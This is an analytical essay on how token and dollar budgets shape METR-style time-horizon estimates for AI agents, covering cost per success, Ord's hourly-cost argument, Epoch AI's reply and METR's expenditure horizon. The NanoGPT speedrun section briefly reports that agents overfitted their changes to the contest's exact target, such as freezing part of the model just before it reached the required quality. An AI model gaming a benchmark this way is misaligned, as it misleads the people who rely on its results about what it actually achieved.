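No one appears to have published refits of METR's version 1.1 trend at several token budgets. METR has checked budgets for individual models, and others have varied the tasks, the human times and the fitted curve. A refit may exist for newer data, since the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues includes robustness checks and time horizon diagnostics.

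The data for such a refit seem to exist. METR publishes its analysis code and raw data, and AISI had token counts for successful runs on METR's tasks, which it used to relate tokens to human time. An analyst who knew the token count at which each successful run finished could cut off all the runs at 1, 2, 4 and 8 million tokens and refit the trend at each budget, using only models whose original limit was at least that high.

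If the doubling time were about the same at 4 and 8 million tokens, the budget would be unlikely to explain much of METR's trend for those models. If the doubling time kept getting shorter as the budget rose, the published doubling time would probably be too long. Censoring existing runs can only simulate smaller budgets, so measuring the models at 50 million tokens would require new runs.

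## Budgets set in money instead of tokens

Refitting a trend at 4 or 8 million tokens gives every model the same number of tokens, but the models may cost very different amounts to run. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to reach an accuracy of roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 reached that accuracy with about 5 million. Token use fell by a factor of almost nine, but the cost fell by a factor of only about three, so GPT-5.2's output tokens must have been nearly three times as expensive as o4-mini's.

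Prices also vary within a single run. Companies generally charge more for output than for input, and least for cached input, which is text stored from an earlier step. Most of what an agent reads is text from earlier steps that can be cached. In the earlier example, an agent that adds 1,000 tokens per step reads about 5 million tokens in 100 steps, but only 100,000 of them are new. At invented prices of $3 per million tokens for new input and $0.30 for cached input, the reading costs about $15 without caching and $1.80 with it. A scaffold that often rewrites the start of the record loses part of this discount, because the stored text no longer matches.

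The same token budget can also allow some models more steps than others, because models differ in how long they reason before each action and in how they split the same text into tokens.

A dollar budget buys a different number of tokens when prices change. Between April 2023 and March 2025, the price per token at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. But Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that a shortage of computing capacity would make access to the best models more expensive. Evaluators who set budgets in dollars should therefore also publish the prices and token counts, so that others can redo the calculation later.

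### Three ways to set the budget

An evaluator can give every model the same number of tokens, the same amount of money, or a fixed share of what it would cost to have a person do the task. This choice can change which of two models ranks higher.

Two imaginary models both need a median of 1 million tokens per human hour, with the same spread as the invented agent used earlier. Model A has an uncapped 50% horizon of four hours and costs $0.50 per million tokens. Model B has an uncapped 50% horizon of eight hours and costs $4 per million tokens. A person costs $100 an hour.

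| Budget per task | Model A's 50% horizon | Model B's 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million tokens | 2.3 hours | 3.0 hours |
| $5 | 3.1 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 5% of the human cost | 3.9 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 20% of the human cost | 4.0 hours | 7.1 hours |

With 5 million tokens each per task, B has the longer time horizon, but it can cost up to $20 per task, compared with $2.50 for A. With $5 each, A has the longer horizon because it gets 10 million tokens and B gets only 1.25 million. The ranking depends on the size of the budget as well as on whether it is set in tokens or money. At $100 per task, B would lead again, with a horizon of about 6.5 hours compared with four for A.

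A budget set as a share of the human cost grows with the task. At 5%, a 15-minute task gets $1.25 and an eight-hour task gets $40. If token needs are proportional to human time, this budget stops the same fraction of runs at every task length, while a fixed budget stops mostly long runs. If every model also needs the same number of dollars per hour of human work, the budget shortens all their 50% horizons by the same factor and doesn't change the doubling time.

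But this rule also stops runs on short tasks. At 5%, only 59% of model B's runs have enough tokens, however short the task is, so B has no 80% horizon. The rule uses the human time both to place the task on the curve and to set its budget. If an evaluator overestimates how long a task takes people, the agent gets too large a budget and too much credit for completing the task.

The best rule depends on the question. Equal dollar budgets make sense for estimating what an attacker with $1,000 could do. A share of the human cost is better for deciding whether to give work to an agent or a person. In its July note on measures of capability, METR calls equal spending on the agent and the person a natural choice for a time horizon, which would mean a share of 100%.

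### What agents cost next to people

In their 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues compared the cost of agents' successful runs with the cost of paying a person to do the same task at $143.61 an hour, the average salary of a mid-level Google engineer divided by 2,000 hours. More than 80% of the successful runs cost less than a tenth as much as the person. They concluded that there was substantial room to spend more on each run, if agents could turn the extra spending into better results. At the time, the performance of most of the models they tested plateaued far below the token limits.

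The comparison favors the agents in some ways. It leaves out failed runs, which users also pay for, and the time a person spends reviewing the work. It also bases the human cost on newcomers' hours. At the same wage, maintainers who work 5 to 18 times as fast would cost 6 to 20% as much, so an agent at 10% of a newcomer's cost may be no cheaper than a maintainer.

### Cost per run and cost per success

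Long runs can still be cheap in absolute terms. The 50-million-token runs that AISI made with Irregular cost about $10 on average, and the most expensive cost less than $60. A run that used all 50 million tokens therefore cost less than $1.20 per million. Irregular's runs of up to 1,000 turns cost less than $1 on easy tasks and up to $20 on medium and most hard ones, though a few of the hardest approached $100. A reliable estimate costs much more than a single run, because it requires many tasks and several runs of each.

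Irregular proposed dividing the total cost of all attempts, including failures, by the number of successes. The result is roughly what a solution will cost a user who can recognize a correct answer and keeps trying until one appears.

Suppose an agent attempts a hard task ten times at $1 per million tokens. Five runs succeed, after 8, 10, 12, 15 and 40 million tokens, and the other five would reach 50 million without succeeding.

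| Budget per run | Total cost | Successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | $50 | 0 | Undefined |
| 8 million | $80 | 1 | $80 |
| 12 million | $114 | 3 | $38 |
| 15 million | $135 | 4 | $34 |
| 40 million | $285 | 5 | $57 |
| 50 million | $335 | 5 | $67 |

With a very small budget, the evaluator pays for ten runs and none succeeds. As the budget grows, the cost per success falls when runs start to succeed, then rises again when most of the money goes to runs that are stuck. AISI and Irregular found this pattern on their difficult tasks, and AISI suggests looking for the budget with the lowest cost per success to avoid both underestimating a model and paying for useless tokens.

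The minimum is a good budget for someone who wants solutions as cheaply as possible, but it is too low for finding out what the agent can do. In the example, the minimum is 15 million tokens, where four of ten runs succeed, but a fifth succeeds at 40 million. That success costs an extra $150, more than four times the average cost per success at the minimum. A company might not pay that, but an attacker who needs only one working exploit might.

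The minimum also depends on which tasks the evaluator combines. Easy tasks produce many early successes, so adding them shifts the minimum towards a small budget at which the agent would fail all the hard tasks. To measure a time horizon, the evaluator should find the minimum separately for the longest tasks and then set the budget well above it.

### Whether longer horizons cost more per hour

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) that METR's trend could be misleading if each new model costs much more to run. He defines an agent's hourly cost as the cost of attempting a task at its 50% horizon, divided by that horizon in human hours. The hourly cost stays the same if horizons and the cost per task both triple every year, but if the cost per task rises faster than horizons do, the best agents become less competitive with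 people even as their horizons grow.

When Ord asked METR for its cost data, METR answered that its total spending wouldn't show what he wanted, because it runs each model at least until performance plateaus and doesn't try to stop there. It spends just enough to reach the plateau on some models and many times more than necessary on others.

Ord used a chart from METR's GPT-5 report that shows how each agent's time horizon rises with spending. Both axes are logarithmic, so all points with the same hourly cost lie on a line with a slope of 1. For each agent, he found the line with the lowest hourly cost that touches the agent's curve, and called the point of contact the sweet spot. Beyond it, the horizon grows more slowly than the spending. He also marked a saturation point, where spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

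Human work costs about $120 an hour, an estimate read from a chart. At the task lengths where their hourly cost was lowest, o3 cost $40 an hour, and Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost only 40 cents each. Costs were much higher near the agents' longest horizons. Grok 4 reached $13 an hour where its horizon began to level off, and o3 reached $350 an hour at its full horizon of 1.5 hours. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so the cost per attempt rose from about $10 to $240 while the task became less than three times as long.

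Agents on the chart with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs at both their sweet spots and their saturation points. Ord considers this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially and that spending on inference accounts for part of METR's trend. If so, horizons at a fixed hourly cost would grow more slowly than the headline horizons.

Ord acknowledges that the chart covers few models, and that he fitted no trend lines and didn't plot costs against release dates. He adds that late jumps in some curves make them harder to read. He also suspects that the OpenAI models look several times too expensive, because METR had estimated their prices from those of o1. A later METR chart that uses tokens instead of money shows a smaller gap between OpenAI's reasoning models and the others, but horizon still correlates with tokens used.

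His suspicion about the prices is probably right. At $350 an hour, an attempt at a 1.5-hour task with o3 cost $525. If the attempt used o3's full limit of about 16 million tokens, it cost $33 per million tokens, compared with at most $1.20 in AISI's full-length runs. The models and price discounts may differ, but a factor of 27 is hard to explain without a large error in the chart. If the true costs were a tenth as high, o3 would cost $35 an hour at its full horizon, much less than a person. At its sweet spot it would cost $4 an hour, still ten times as much as Grok 4.

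The data are also weak evidence of a trend over time. The costs at the sweet spots are more relevant than those near a plateau to whether affordable horizons are growing more slowly, and Grok 4 is an exception on them. It came out after o3, yet it cost no more per hour at its sweet spot than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The high costs near a plateau add little to the horizons. By Ord's definition, halving the spending at a saturation point shortens the horizon by only about 7%, so METR could have measured almost the same horizons much more cheaply.

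In February 2026, Epoch AI addressed Ord's cost analysis in a reply that was mainly about a related essay of his. It pointed out that he had included only models that were state of the art at release. After that, the cost of reaching the same level of capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold per year, as companies train smaller models to match larger ones, models reason more concisely, and hardware improves. If the first AI to complete a project costs $50,000, the same result might cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after that. In the FrontierMath example, the cost fell threefold in eight months, which is about fivefold per year, the low end of this range.

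Epoch AI adds that the decline may slow. Models below a certain size may not be good general agents, and small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be more brittle than you would expect from their benchmark scores.

Epoch AI and Ord could both be right, because Ord is concerned with the cost of the longest time horizon when a model first reaches it. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of a given benchmark score had fallen very fast, but that much of the benchmark progress had required more expensive models.

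Falling prices would reduce the slowdown Ord describes but not remove it. Suppose the longest horizons double every six months, and their hourly cost at release doubles every year. If the cost of a fixed capability then falls fivefold per year, the wait for a new horizon to fall to a given hourly cost grows by about five months each year. Horizons at that hourly cost would double every 8.6 months instead of every six. If the cost of a fixed capability fell tenfold per year, they would double every 7.8 months.

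Redwood Research also disagrees with Ord's conclusion and thinks most recent progress probably doesn't come from unsustainable spending on inference. METR doesn't appear to have published a direct reply. METR could test Ord's conclusion by using actual prices to plot each model's hourly cost at the sweet spot against its release date.

### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed a measure in which the budget is the result instead of a setting. An agent's expenditure horizon is the largest amount of money at which it still does at least as well on a problem as a person who spends the same amount:

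E = sup{x ≥ 0 : s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)}

Here s_A(x) and s_H(x) are the scores that the agent and the person reach by spending x dollars, and sup means the upper end of the set. Suppose people improve a program by 1% for every $2,500, while an agent improves it by 1.5% for $500 and then makes no further progress. A person who spends $500 improves it by only 0.2%. The person catches up at $3,750, which is the agent's expenditure horizon.

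Running the same agent again doesn't necessarily extend its lead. According to METR, this is because an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement. Once it has found those, running it again adds little, whereas people keep finding other improvements.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as quickly as possible on eight graphics processors. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to less than two. METR interviewed two leading contributors and had a language model estimate the work behind each record. It concluded that a 1% improvement takes people about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

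Six models then each got one run, starting from a record of 85.56 seconds set in March 2026. A run could cost up to $10,000 over five days, including the use of 32 graphics processors. METR remeasured the agents' solutions afterwards, because random variation in training times can look like progress. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had made no real improvement, so their expenditure horizons were zero. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 made the largest improvement, about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 achieved about 1%.

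The project's maintainer would have accepted about 60% of Opus 4.8's improvement and half of GPT-5.5's. Much of the rest was too closely fitted to the contest's exact target. For example, one change froze part of the model just before the model reached the required quality. METR estimates that people have put about $250,000 worth of work into the contest, so even the longest agent horizon is small compared with the human effort.

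The results depend heavily on the assumed human cost.

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR says the models stay in roughly the same order, but GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead under the lowest assumption. The $14,400 is also more than METR allowed any run to spend, so using that figure assumes that Opus 4.8 would have made no further progress past that limit. Experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks a better scaffold would reduce this. But cheaper experiments wouldn't change the horizons much if the agents still got stuck at the same point.

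The expenditure horizon has no finite value for an agent that beats people at every budget. METR expects the measure to fail this way if agents become good enough, and suggests instead comparing what agents and people spend to reach the same score. The estimate is also unstable when the agent's and the person's curves rise at nearly the same rate, because a small error in either curve can then move the crossing point a long way.

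Unlike a time horizon, an expenditure horizon is measured on a single problem with a continuous score, and it requires both the agent's and the person's results over a range of budgets. It therefore can't replace the time horizon on tasks scored only as right or wrong. At $150 an hour, Opus 4.8's expenditure horizon of $3,300 equals 22 hours of human work, but that doesn't mean the model would complete half of all 22-hour software tasks.

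METR acknowledges that the time horizon method doesn't fully specify a budget. It considers this less important when agents stop improving at a cost far below a person's, and more important when they are still improving at a similar cost. At AISI's highest rate of $1.20 per million tokens, METR's largest published budget of 32 million tokens would cost about $38. At the wage Kwa and colleagues use, a person would cost about $1,150 for an eight-hour task. At the same token rate, that would buy nearly the billion tokens that Epoch AI originally allowed for most of MirrorCode's programs.
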